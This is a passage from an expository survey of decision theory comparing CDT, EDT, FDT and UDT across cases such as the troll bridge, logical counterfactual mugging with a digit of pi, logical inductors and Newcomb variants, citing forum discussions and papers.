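The supposition changes the past, since the programmers must have written B. This is the backtracking that Lewis's account of counterfactuals was meant to exclude. The supposition can also change too much about the world. Suppose the robot has faced the same two doors many times, and the left one has always paid $10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite that history. If people write such programs mostly in worlds where the right door pays $100, the robot would go right because of the payoff in a world it has good reason to think isn't its own.

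Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect maximiser going right when left is obviously better. That is a fair objection to logical counterfactuals, but it doesn't improve the robot's estimate of what is behind the right-hand door. She compares the difficulty to the smoking lesion problem, because the robot treats its act as a sign of what kind of program it is. She describes the proposal as unfinished.

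### The troll bridge

In the *Troll Bridge* problem, the chicken rule itself makes an agent choose badly, a result due to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, worth 10, or wade through a stream, worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10. In the first version, the troll does this only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Nearly every mathematician thinks Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

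The agent is like proof-based UDT and takes the act with the highest utility it can prove. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing is worth −10, and that I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing is worth something better. I have then proved two incompatible values for an act that I take, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing is worth −10.
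4. So if it is provable that crossing is worth −10, then crossing is worth −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing is worth −10.

The agent wades through the stream instead of crossing the bridge. That is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. Its reason is harder to accept, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, when it ought to be unsure what would happen.

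An agent that uses probabilities can also refuse to cross, even when crossing looks worthwhile. If its credence that its reasoning is sound is q, crossing would seem to be worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which is 9.8 when q is 99%. Suppose this agent follows a chicken rule for probabilities, which makes it cross if its credence in crossing is ever zero, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent had proved that crossing was worth −10, only the rule could make it cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem applies again, and the agent becomes certain that crossing would cause an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion.

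Letting the agent experiment doesn't help either. If it sometimes crosses at random, the troll can count that as a dumb reason too. The post claims that an agent based on a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to unproved statements, could cross safely for a long time and then stop for good once it found the argument, though the post omits the proof. (Random experiments have another limitation. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a job applicant whose interviewer can read her code. A theft at random might go unpunished, but a policy of stealing would cost her the job, so she would learn the wrong lesson from the random theft.)

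The troll bridge therefore defeats proof-based UDT and the chicken rule, along with random exploration, which the post treats as a close relative of the rule. Eisenstat originally aimed the example at another proposal, which judged counterfactuals by the length of their proofs. The results for the other repairs are less clear. Someone drawing FDT's graph by hand can leave out any arrow from the agent's output to the consistency of arithmetic, and the agent then crosses. But this relies on a human's judgement about what depends on what, which a theory was supposed to supply. An agent that forgets how it reasons can safely cross in the first version, but in the second it has forgotten what the troll responds to. Under Taylor's proposal, the answer depends on which other program the agent imagines being. If it imagines its own code with an exception added for this bridge, the troll might well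 consider that dumb.

In the second version, the troll punishes a way of thinking, so one might object that the problem is unfair. That objection doesn't apply to the first version, where the troll's rule concerns arithmetic rather than the agent. As long as arithmetic is consistent, everyone who crosses gets 10.

Another reader of the post found the agent's reasoning sane, arguing that if the agent crossed, it must have proved its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent and the bridge would blow up. The post's author replies that a chess player shouldn't reject a queen sacrifice just because only a bad player would make it and a bad player would bungle the moves that follow. The player has to work out where the move leads before judging it. This seems right, and it also explains why the post compares the bridge to the smoking lesion. The agent treats crossing as a symptom of its own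 inconsistency, much as Susan would treat smoking as a symptom of the lesion if she gave it up to avoid bad news.

### Whether anyone decides while knowing the answer

People easily take the $10, and a sceptic can argue that these puzzles come from giving an agent knowledge that nobody has while still deciding. In the discussion of *Embedded Agency*, one commenter asks why an agent that knows its own act would reason about a different one. In the commenter's view, the agent would examine its algorithm, see that it takes the $10, and stop, and anything that took the $5 would be a different agent.

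Demski and Garrabrant accept that people can handle this choice. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, and think she would have to be blind to do it. This does her no harm, because her absurd belief is about the worse option, while the program's is about the better one. The example matters to them because it shows that nobody can say precisely what an agent does when it considers an act it won't take. They say they aren't predicting that intelligent machines will run into trouble by inferring their own acts.

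Programs can read their own code, however, so a designer can't assume that they won't know what they will choose. Vladimir Nesov adds that a program that seems to have found out what it will do must still respond to that finding. It may be running inside somebody's prediction, or in a situation that its own response will make impossible, and nothing forces it to act as it found it would. The commenter replied that a program whose findings can be wrong just needs a better way of analysing code. But a better analyser wouldn't help the program with the two bills, because its proof that it will take the $5 is already correct.

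The sceptic's best option is to design agents that disregard what they prove about their own acts, but Garrabrant gives a case in which this isn't enough. Two programs with the same code each choose between $5 and $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Each ignores proofs about its own choice because it always assigns a tiny probability to choosing otherwise. It can prove that the two will act alike, so taking the $10 with probability p has an expected value of 5 + 5p dollars. But by Löb's theorem it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, which gives the same plan an expected value of 5 − 5p dollars. If each program defaults to the $5 when its proofs conflict, both take the $5, and the proof about the twin is correct.

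The commenter who had proposed the tiny chance replied that if each program really had one, neither could prove that they would act alike. Garrabrant thinks a genuinely random source, which nothing else in the world responds to, lets an agent reason as CDT recommends. That would get the program its $10 when it faces the two bills alone, but it doesn't explain how an FDT agent's choice bears on its twin's.

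## A coin toss replaced by a digit of pi

The program with two bills went wrong by proving something about its own act, but a calculation about something else can also get in the way of a good plan. In the logical counterfactual mugging, the honest predictor offers the woman the same bargain as before, with a distant digit of pi in place of the coin. He chooses the digit's position before either of them knows the digit. If it is even, he asks her for $10. If it is odd, he gives her $100, provided he predicts that she would have paid had it been even. She calculates that the digit is even, and he asks for the $10.

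Five of the ten digits are even, so before she did the calculation, paying was worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45. Now it is worth −$10, and refusing is worth $0. These figures are the same as in the original bargain, but a coin that landed heads could have landed tails, whereas this digit is not odd in any possible world. Her earlier self may also have known just as much about the world, having made all the same observations but not yet done the calculation.

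Dai designed UDT so that the woman would pay after losing a coin toss, but she may refuse when a digit of pi replaces the coin. UDT uses the credences she held before she *observed* anything, and a digit of pi isn't an observation. If those credences already include all mathematics, they give an even digit a probability of 1, so paying is worth −$10. In a comment on Schmied's *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), Dai says the first versions of UDT do update on logic. A theory that recommends paying has to be logically updateless, meaning it evaluates her options without using the results of certain calculations, even ones she has already done.

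Standard decision theory barely addresses this case. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that the dominant theories assume logical omniscience, which means that an agent can always do every relevant calculation. Such an agent can work out any digit of pi, so it is never uncertain when betting on one. We need a theory of reasonable credences about mathematics to describe the woman before she did the sum.

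### Prices for unproved statements

*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, presents such a theory. It replaces the familiar Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one by one although together they are certain to lose her money. Anyone whose credences break the laws of probability is vulnerable to one, and many philosophers take this as a reason to obey those laws. But as Demski and colleagues explain, the argument assumes that the bookie knows every logical consequence of the bookie's own beliefs. Such a bookie can also take money from someone who is merely unsure about a digit of pi, though that uncertainty is hardly a fault. Garrabrant and his colleagues therefore require only that nobody can exploit a person's credences *easily*.

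The agent's credences can be treated as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price each day is the agent's credence in it. The traders are computer programs with limited time to calculate each day's trades. Meanwhile, a theorem prover derives consequences of some axioms and outputs them. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is an algorithm that sets prices so that none of these traders ever exploits the market.

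Suppose the market prices "this digit is even" and "this digit is odd" at 40 cents each. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and be sure of getting $1 back, without knowing anything about the digit. If this kind of mispricing kept happening, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the two prices must eventually add up to about $1.

Now suppose that they do add up, but the market charges 90 cents for "even" at one distant position after another. A trader that sells one share at each position collects 90 cents per share and pays out $1 on about half of the shares, for an average profit of 40 cents. After 1,000 digits, it has made about $400. The price must therefore approach 50 cents for digits that no trader can calculate in time. When the theorem prover proves that a particular digit is even, the price of "even" for that digit goes to $1. It may rise earlier if some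 trader has found a quick way to calculate the digit.

The criterion concerns only the long run. An inductor can make any mistake for a while, as long as it doesn't repeat it forever, so its prices in the first few days can be almost anything.

### Deciding by the market's prices

A program can use these prices to make decisions. On day n, let A be the program's output, U its utility, and E_n an expected value calculated from that day's prices. The program outputs

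the act a that maximises E_n(U | A = a)

This is EDT for an agent that is unsure what its own code will output. Conditioning on "my program outputs this act" doesn't require dividing by zero, because the market still assigns each act a nonzero probability. If the woman used this rule before the digit was known, she would expect $45 from being someone who pays.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two ways in which the rule fails. One appears when the program chooses between the $5 and $10 bills. Traders can make conditional bets, which the market calls off if the condition is false. Suppose a trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the program gets $5 if it takes the $5, and gets nothing if it takes the $10. No other trader is rich enough to move the prices, so the program takes the $5. The bet about the $5 is correct, and the market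 calls off the bet about the $10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day, so its false prediction about the $10 is never tested, as with the spurious proof.

The example depends on a rich and perverse trader, which may seem unfair. One reader suggested adding wealthy traders to keep the price of every act above some minimum, but that wouldn't help, because the rich trader loses money only if the program sometimes takes the $10. Another reader pointed out that the example no longer works if the market's prices obey the rules of logic and every proved statement has a price of $1. This solves the case of two bills, where a short proof shows what each is worth, but the inductor was meant to handle choices in which no such proof is available.

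The program could also choose an act at random now and then, so that bets about rare acts are sometimes settled. But an act taken at random can have different consequences from the same act taken on purpose. Suppose the program gets the bill it takes, plus $100 times the market's credence that it will take the $5. That credence is the same whether or not the program is experimenting that day, so in every experiment, taking the $10 earns $5 more than taking the $5. The program learns to take the $10, the market learns to expect this, and the program ends up with about $10 a day when it could have had $105. For the same reason, it learns to defect against an opponent who tries to imitate it.

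The other failure is that the program can't ignore what it has calculated. In the post's example, there is a new bit each day, 0 or 1, that the program knows and a much stronger predictor doesn't. The program can take $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. Let the reward be $100. When the bit is 0, the program sees no chance of a reward and takes the $10. When the bit is 1, it has no more control over what it would have done with a 0, so it takes the $10 again. It averages $10. If it took the $5 whenever the bit was 0, it would average

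½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = $57.50

The post argues that this kind of case is common. People who don't know a secret sometimes refuse to answer questions about it, despite some social harm to themselves, so that their refusal won't reveal anything when they do know one.

An ordinary Bayesian could apply UDT here. Her present credences come from updating earlier ones, so she can use the earlier ones to choose a policy. An inductor's credences are prices that change as some traders get richer and others go broke, and there is no original set of credences from which the later ones follow by conditioning.

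*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* was an early attempt to design an agent that doesn't update on calculations. It instead produced an agent that doesn't update on which logical theory it is in. A digit of pi is the same in every consistent theory with enough arithmetic to calculate it, so being unsure which theory is true doesn't make the agent unsure of the digit. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* examines what the agent could do if it already had a trustworthy account of logical counterfactuals. This reduces the problem to another unsolved one, since nobody has such an account.

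### A quick plan for a slow calculation

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, suggested running the inductor twice. The program first runs it briefly and uses those early prices to choose a policy, which is a small program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an act. Then the main program runs the inductor for much longer and performs the act the policy returns. If the full calculation takes n steps, the early one might take only log n, or about 20 steps when n is a million.

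In the logical mugging, the early state doesn't know whether the digit is even, so it gives each parity a credence of one half. It compares "pay if the digit is even" with "refuse whatever happens" and finds the first worth $45 and the second nothing. The later state calculates the digit, finds that it is even, and pays. The early state is a stage that the same program really runs, which partly answers DiGiovanni's complaint about other cases, that sometimes no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind anyone. But it doesn't explain why the later state, which knows more, ought to follow the early state's plan.

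Demski shows that the method gives good results in several other problems:

- *A weak predictor.* A Newcomb predictor has less computing power than the agent, who can simply calculate what he put in the opaque box. An agent who uses that knowledge takes both boxes, and the predictor learns to expect it. But if the predictor can follow the short calculation that picks the policy, he responds to the policy, so the early state picks one-boxing.
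- *Planting flowers.* A designer runs a program only if she has checked that it will plant flowers, which is a nuisance for the program but better than never existing. If the early state doesn't yet know whether the program exists, it chooses to plant them.
- *The letter about termites.* The early state chooses not to pay, for the same reason as an FDT agent.

With the two bills, the program also has to try policies at random now and then, and it settles on taking the $10. Demski thinks the method fails at the troll bridge. However slowly the early stage grows, it eventually becomes long enough to find the argument against crossing. (Paul Christiano, commenting on the post, doubted that this argument goes through.)

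Demski calls the idea "just a dirty trick". It solves more problems at once than any other trick he knew of, but it gives no guidance on how long the early stage should be.

### How early to choose

Everything depends on that length. If h is the early state's credence that the digit is even, then paying is worth 100 − 110h to it, as with the biased coin. An invented example shows what happens as the early stage gets longer:

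| State that chooses the policy | Credence that the digit is even | Worth of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very early, with arbitrary beliefs | 0.97 | −$6.70 | Refuse |
| Later, with sensible beliefs but no digit | 0.50 | $45 | Pay |
| Later still, with the digit calculated | 1 | −$10 | Refuse |

Some digits are quick to calculate, so a program that is to pay in those cases too must choose its policy even earlier, when its other beliefs are less accurate. The danger is greater than the figure of 0.97 suggests, because a very early state may be wrong about more than the digit. It has to understand what the predictor is doing and how the agent's response affects the predictor, and a program that can't yet calculate the digit may not be able to work that out either.

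Armstrong asked whether the agent could look out for muggings at the very start and decide at once how to respond. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging. The AI researcher Richard Ngo later proposed adding a stage, so that the agent uses a still earlier state to decide how to use the early one, and then uses the early one to decide how to act on the last. Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, replied that more stages can help in particular cases but only move the difficulty. An agent with foolish beliefs hasn't updated on enough, but one that knows the digit has updated on too much. To stop updating at the right point, the agent has to know which information it will want to have used, which takes either long thought or lucky starting beliefs.

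Soto's argument seems right as a claim about every possible problem at once, but it doesn't settle whether some stopping point works well for the problems an agent is likely to meet. Demski would rely on human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside. He thinks an agent that updates too little may hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one that updates too much may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does.

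Knowing the digit may also do no harm, despite what the table suggests. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers an idealised inductor that has seen enough of a sequence to be nearly sure of a distant digit. This agent refuses to pay when the digit puts the reward in an unreal world. When the digit does bring a reward, being willing to pay costs the agent nothing, so it is willing, and the predictor rewards it. With the present figures, the agent gets $100 for odd digits and nothing for even ones, an average of $50, while the woman who always pays averages $45.

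The post calls this the best outcome, but it requires a predictor who asks what the agent, knowing what it actually knows, would do if he told it that the digit was even. If he instead imagines the digit being even throughout the agent's reasoning, the imagined agent knows that the digit is even and refuses, so the real agent gets nothing for odd digits either. As with the demonstration flips of the biased coin, the woman can safely use a piece of knowledge only if the predictor holds it fixed when he reasons about her.

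Somebody who finds all this too fragile could instead favor an agent that ignores observations when that helps but always updates on calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It loses money to predictors who bet on digits of pi, though it can still commit to a choice before doing a particular calculation. Whether these losses outweigh the benefit depends on how common such predictors are, and nobody has given much reason to think they are common.

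### Belief states in place of observations

In their 2023 report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, Soto and Demski added conditions to logical induction so that they could define a version of UDT for it. They also tried chains of delegation like the one Ngo later suggested. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto wrote that a really satisfactory way to build an updateless agent probably doesn't exist, and he named his work with Demski as a main source of that view. Demski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the report's version of UDT was "not a very good one" and had not led to a theorem about when such an agent would trust its later selves.

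Their own paper ends with a sketch of what might work better. UDT chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every observation, so they need something to serve as the observation when an agent learns by thinking. A list of the statements it has proved isn't enough, since an agent that has thought for longer may also have better guesses about what it hasn't proved. They propose using the agent's whole belief state. A policy then assigns an act to every list of prices the inductor might arrive at. For example, it could include the rule "pay if the price of 'the digit is even' is $1".

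To compare such policies, the agent needs a credence in each possible list of prices. But on any day the market prices only a limited number of statements. A statement listing all of that day's prices is much longer than any of those statements, so the market has no price for it.

Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work that the paper describes, found a way to supply the missing credences. The inductor's guarantee depends only on the prices of "small" statements, the ones that traders buy and sell, so one can set the prices of "large" statements freely. His Bayesian logical induction sets them by two main rules:

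- Today's credence in a statement, on the supposition that tomorrow's prices will be a certain list, is the price that the list gives the statement.
- Today's price for a statement is the average of the prices it might have tomorrow, weighted by today's credence in each possible list.

Suppose that "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today. The agent might think it 80% likely that the calculation won't be finished tomorrow and the price will stay the same, 10% likely that the price will go to $1, and 10% likely that it will go to zero. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5, as the second rule requires. If the price goes to $1, the agent has learned which list is correct and has updated on it in the ordinary Bayesian way. Calculating a digit is now something like making an observation, and an updateless agent can go back to the credences it had before the calculation.

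An agent can also satisfy the two rules by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. It would then give any change zero probability, so it couldn't update in the normal way if prices did change. Demski and colleagues therefore regard the construction as incomplete.

A UDT agent also needs sensible beliefs about what follows if it responds in a given way to a given list of prices, and these are beliefs about large statements too. The paper mentions two further conditions that might help. One is that the agent's expected value for the sum of two quantities equals the sum of its expected values for each. The other, which Soto suggested, is that an agent who believes something about every number should believe it about each particular number, even when the statement is very long. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work for an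 agent that is unsure of its own calculations.

Even with a proof, the agent's early beliefs would still be arbitrary. The researchers want an agent that acts as if it had updated on its calculations whenever that is an advantage, as in the version of the biased coin problem where the predictor takes the demonstration flips into account. Bad early beliefs would then do little harm. The researchers say it isn't clear how to achieve this, partly because they are still working out what counts as an observation.

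### Whether she might have miscalculated

Such an agent would give up a real $10 because of what would have happened if an even number had been odd. Schmied argues in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* that advice of this kind always relies on some unusual view of reality. The agent might believe that other branches of reality exist and that its choice affects them, that its choice can make its present situation impossible, or that it might be an abstract computation and not a person in the world. Schmied is sympathetic to such views and objects only that FDT's defenders seldom state them.

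Dai agrees that the coin and the digit differ here. With a coin, an agent can believe that every possible world exists, and then it has no reason to stop caring about worlds it doesn't see. He finds it much harder to believe that all the impossible worlds exist too.

Schmied's response was to ask whether the problem of the digit is really the problem of the coin in disguise. Finding out a mathematical fact is still an experience, he says, and an experience can mislead. When the predictor asks for money because the twentieth digit of pi is even, the woman may be a computation that falsely believes it is even, while in the real world it is odd and her willingness to pay earns a reward. She then has to consider only a world in which she has made a mistake, and there is nothing impossible about that. (He gives the twentieth digit as 8. It is 6, or 4 if you count the 3 at the start, so he has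 at least shown that people do make such mistakes.)

Her actual doubts are usually too small to justify paying, however. Let e be her credence that she has miscalculated. Paying is then worth

100 × e − 10 × (1 − e) = 110e − 10

which is positive only if e is above 1/11, or about 9%. If she has checked the digit on two computers and puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million, paying still costs her almost exactly $10. To get the $45 back, she has to use the credence of one half that she had before she did the sum. So she must set aside what she has learned in any case, and the chance of a mistake only gives her a possible world to think about while she does it.

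Another participant answered Schmied with an argument from Soto's 2023 report. To find out what an agent would do after a different coin toss, a predictor can run the agent's algorithm with a different observation, and this involves no contradiction. With a digit of pi, the predictor can tell the simulated agent that the digit is odd when it is even, but she may calculate it in her head and notice the lie. She might even conclude that she is in a simulation. If the digit had been odd, her calculation would have come out odd as well, so the predictor needs to falsify that too. But there is no principled way to say which part of her thinking counts as calculating the digit.

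Schmied replied that some part of it obviously does, so the difficulty is technical. He is right about a woman who reads the digit off a calculator, because the predictor can change the number on the screen, and a faulty screen is an ordinary possibility. But suppose she can check the result by a second method, or knows a theorem that links this digit to other results. If the predictor changes only one calculation, its result will conflict with the others. If he changes all of them, he has to decide how much of the rest of her mathematics to change, which is the problem of logical counterfactuals again. Soto's argument therefore succeeds for agents who can check their work thoroughly, who are also the least likely to make an honest mistake.

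Others in the discussion denied that any view of reality is needed. One of them said that an agent can have ordinary beliefs about what exists and still judge an act good because it belongs to the most successful strategy. Schmied asked in what sense refusing is successful for a program that somebody creates and blackmails in the same instant. The answer was that the program has a model of the world and a definite way of changing its own strategy within the model, and refusing gives the best results there. That is reasonable for blackmail or a coin toss, but for the digit of pi the model would also need to include a world where the digit is odd, and nobody has yet said what else would be different in that world.

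## How the theories compare across the cases

The digit of pi is the last of the nine cases. The table gives each theory's recommendation for exact twins, for the driver with his original payoffs, and for choosers in the later cases who have already learned the facts of their situation. An asterisk marks a recommendation that depends on a further assumption.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT 1.0 | UDT 1.1 |
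|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes* | one box* | one box* | one box* | one box* |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain* | smoke | smoke* | smoke* |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Absent-minded driver | continue with probability 2/3* | 2/3* | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | refuse | refuse | pay | pay | pay |
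| Transparent boxes, both full | take both | take both | leave the $1,000 | leave the $1,000 | leave the $1,000 |
| Bomb | right* | right | left* | left* | left* |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay* | pay* | pay* |
| Digit of pi | refuse | refuse | pay* | pay* | pay* |

The assumptions differ from case to case:

- *Newcomb's problem.* A CDT agent takes one box if she thinks she may be the predictor's simulation and cares about the real woman. An EDT agent takes both if she privately knows what he forecast. FDT and UDT agents take one box only if the forecast depends on their reasoning, and not on something like eye colour.
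- *Smoking lesion.* An EDT agent smokes if she has already noticed the urge through which the lesion works. A UDT agent smokes if her program's output tells her nothing about the lesion. Dai's formula looks evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues think that he and FDT's authors have the same kind of dependence in mind.
- *Absent-minded driver.* The CDT agent needs thirder credences and the EDT agent halver ones.
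- *Bomb.* FDT and UDT agents go left only if the simulated woman also saw a bomb. A CDT agent may go left too, if she expects to and thinks she is the simulation.
- *Counterfactual mugging.* The agent's starting credences must not give too much weight to a predictor who rewards people for refusing.
- *Digit of pi.* Her starting credences must leave the digit open.

The last three columns are identical. To separate UDT 1.0 from UDT 1.1, we need a case like the two buttons, where an agent has to coordinate her responses to different observations. FDT can match either one, because it has one version for acts and another for policies.

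The table has no column for theories built on logical inductors because their answers depend on when they choose. A program that uses the inductor's current market prices to condition on its own output gives the answers in the EDT column, and refuses to pay once it has calculated the digit. Demski's two-stage program gives the answers in the UDT 1.1 column in cases where its early stage has learned how the predictor works but hasn't yet found the answer.

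CDT and EDT agents act differently only in the first three rows of the table. In the last five, they act the same way as each other but differently from agents following any of the other theories. The table therefore shows two disagreements, one about what to suppose when evaluating an option and one about whether to use what one has learned.

### Six theories from two choices

MacDermott and colleagues separate these disputes with graphs in which every variable has a second variable above it that determines how it responds to its causes. For a decision, the second variable is the agent's decision rule, a function from what she observes to what she does. An accurate forecast depends on the rule rather than the act, which keeps the transparent-box case coherent. A predictor who tried to forecast the act itself would always be wrong about a woman who took one box exactly when the million was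 missing, but he can still predict how she would respond to a full box.

An updateful theory compares acts given what the agent has observed, while an updateless theory compares rules for responding to observations, without conditioning on any observation. Either kind can use any of the three supposition rules. The functional versions use a model that includes logical as well as physical dependence.

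| Theory | Value to maximise | Model | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(U ∣ Act, Obs) | either | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | E(U ∣ do(Act), Obs) | physical | both | both | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E(U ∣ do(Act), Obs) | logical | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E(U ∣ Rule) | either | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E(U ∣ do(Rule)) | physical | one box | one box | defect |
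| FDT | E(U ∣ do(Rule)) | logical | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT has the oddest row, because it takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against a twin. In Newcomb's problem, an intervention on the act cuts its link to the rule and leaves the forecast unchanged. An intervention on the rule changes both the act and the forecast, so the agent takes one box. With the twins, she imagines the intervention as changing how the shared source code compiles in her own machine. Her twin's copy compiles as before, so she defects. She would cooperate only if she imagined the code compiling differently everywhere, which requires the logical model. Ignoring observations can't help her, because the twins have observed nothing that would tell them apart.

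MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which varying the rule differs from varying the act, if the agent conditions on her observations in both cases. Newcomb's original problem seems to be such a problem for a causal reasoner. She has no relevant observation to ignore, yet she takes one box if she intervenes on her rule and both if she intervenes on her act. So "updateless" covers two changes, ignoring observations and moving from act to rule, and only the second matters here.

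*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026), a forum post that maps the proposed combinations, attributes the difference to where the agent intervenes. If she describes her options as policies but still intervenes at the boxes, she takes both boxes, which is why Everitt and colleagues could prove that their policy version of CDT agrees with the ordinary one. She takes one box only if she evaluates the policy from a point before the forecast, when adopting it could have affected what the predictor did. A causal theorist can fairly ask why an agent who is already past that point should evaluate her policy from there.

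Updateful FDT reverses the arrow between rule and act, so that choosing an act settles what the rule must be. Its row matches EDT's, but the two theories differ on the termite letter. The termites don't depend on anybody's procedure, so an updateful FDT agent keeps her $1,000 while an EDT agent pays. This theory would suit someone who thinks her choice settles her twin's but sees no point in leaving $1,000 behind once the million is visible. She would presumably also refuse to pay the driver after reaching town.

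MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They find that the two seem to differ only on problems like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

It also needs much less information. An EDT agent can estimate her figures by watching similar people face the same problem. A CDT agent needs an experiment in which something outside the situation assigns acts at random, so that no predictor could have foreseen them. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would have to assign whole decision rules. Nobody knows what experiment would reveal the results of a *logical* intervention. For anyone who doubts that the troublesome lesions exist, this difference is a good practical reason to prefer updateless EDT.

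### A third choice, and how the choices interact

Every theory so far has ranked options by expected utility. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* treats this as answering only the first of three questions. A theory has to specify how to score a prospect (the distribution of outcomes attached to an option), which supposition rule produces the prospect, and how choices made before and after learning something fit together. The naive, sophisticated and resolute travellers gave different answers to the last question, and updateless agents give another. Most writers on FDT and UDT keep the scoring rule fixed and argue about the other two questions.

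The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is a different scoring rule. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility is the special case where r(p) = p. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to gains that aren't certain. Suppose her utility is linear in money and Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time. If she lets the forecast vary with her choice, the options are worth:

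- one box: 0.99² × 1,000,000 = $980,100
- both boxes: 1,000 + 0.01² × 1,000,000 = $1,100

She still takes one box. But if she holds the forecast fixed, taking both dominates, so she takes both however cautious she is. Her choice in this problem depends almost entirely on the supposition rule.

In the counterfactual mugging, the scoring rule can decide the matter. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 and offers a reward of Z dollars. Judged before the toss, the cautious agent values paying at

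−100 + ¼ × (Z + 100)

and so she pays only if the reward is above $300. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser pays for anything above $100. At $250, two updateless agents with the same beliefs about the predictor therefore give opposite answers.

The cautious agent runs into difficulties when she has to choose again after learning something. Suppose a fair coin gives her $100 on tails, while on heads she must choose between $30 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Before the toss, planning to take the $30 is worth 30 + ¼ × 70 = $47.50 and planning to gamble is worth (¾)² × 100 = $56.25, so she plans to gamble. Once the coin has landed heads, the gamble is worth only ¼ × 100 = $25, so she prefers the $30.

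If she applies her rule afresh at each step, someone can exploit reversals like this by offering a series of trades that she accepts one at a time and that together leave her worse off however events turn out. If she instead chooses a complete plan that no other plan beats in every state, and carries it out, no trades she foresaw can leave her worse off in every state. Her scoring rule is the same in both cases. The post concludes that asking whether a scoring rule is coherent makes little sense until we know what the agent does with her earlier plans.

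For the theories in this comparison, the most useful of the post's compatibility results concerns expected utility. An agent who solves her problem again after each observation will do what a resolute agent does, in any situation that had some chance of arising, provided that:

- she updates her credences by ordinary conditioning
- her utilities don't change
- the probabilities of events don't depend on which plan she chose
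- she can combine what one plan prescribes in one branch with what another prescribes elsewhere
- she breaks ties consistently

When all the conditions hold, a plan's value today is the average of the values its parts will have later, so the best plan consists of the best parts. The walker with her umbrella satisfies every condition. The traveller in the desert violates the third, because her chance of reaching town depends on what she plans to do there. The women facing the transparent boxes, the Bomb and the mugger violate it too. Ulysses violates the second. The absent-minded driver arguably violates the fourth, since he can't plan to exit at one junction and continue at the other when they look the same to him.

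### Four ways to decide which theory wins

Supporters of FDT and UDT often say that their theory wins. Paul Christiano, quoted in Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, thinks academic philosophers' lack of interest in this work comes largely from disagreement about what the project of decision theory is and what words like "right" mean. Supporters could be judging "winning" by at least four standards, which can rank the same theories differently.

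Neal's predictor who sorts people into categories shows this well. In his example, about 31.1% of all the opaque boxes are full, including every box in the smaller category. Suppose that everyone who takes one box follows EDT and everyone who takes both follows CDT. (An FDT agent would take both here.)

By the average winnings of each theory's followers, EDT is far ahead, with $770,000 against $231,000.

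A second standard is the value of the choice given everything the agent now knows. If a woman who doesn't know her category treats her choice as evidence about the box, she gets the same two figures. If she keeps her credence that the box is full at 31.1% whichever option she considers, taking one box is worth about $311,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This standard can't settle the dispute, because applying it requires a rule for what to suppose about the box when evaluating each option, and each theory's choice comes out best under its own rule. Once she learns her category, the rules agree that taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

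Sjölander proposes a measure for a policy-maker who could teach everyone to follow one theory. He writes it E(U(d)), the average utility that would result from an intervention setting the whole population's decision theory to d. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the forecast can depend on people's traits and also on the theory they follow. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box forecast when the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, CDT does better when

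Δ < 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000

or less than a tenth of a percentage point. In Neal's example the forecasts depend only on category, so Δ is zero. A population of CDT agents would average about $312,000 and a population of EDT agents about $311,000, provided the predictor doesn't carry out a new survey. If he instead read people's theories with 99% accuracy, Δ would be 0.98, and EDT would win by $990,000 to $11,000.

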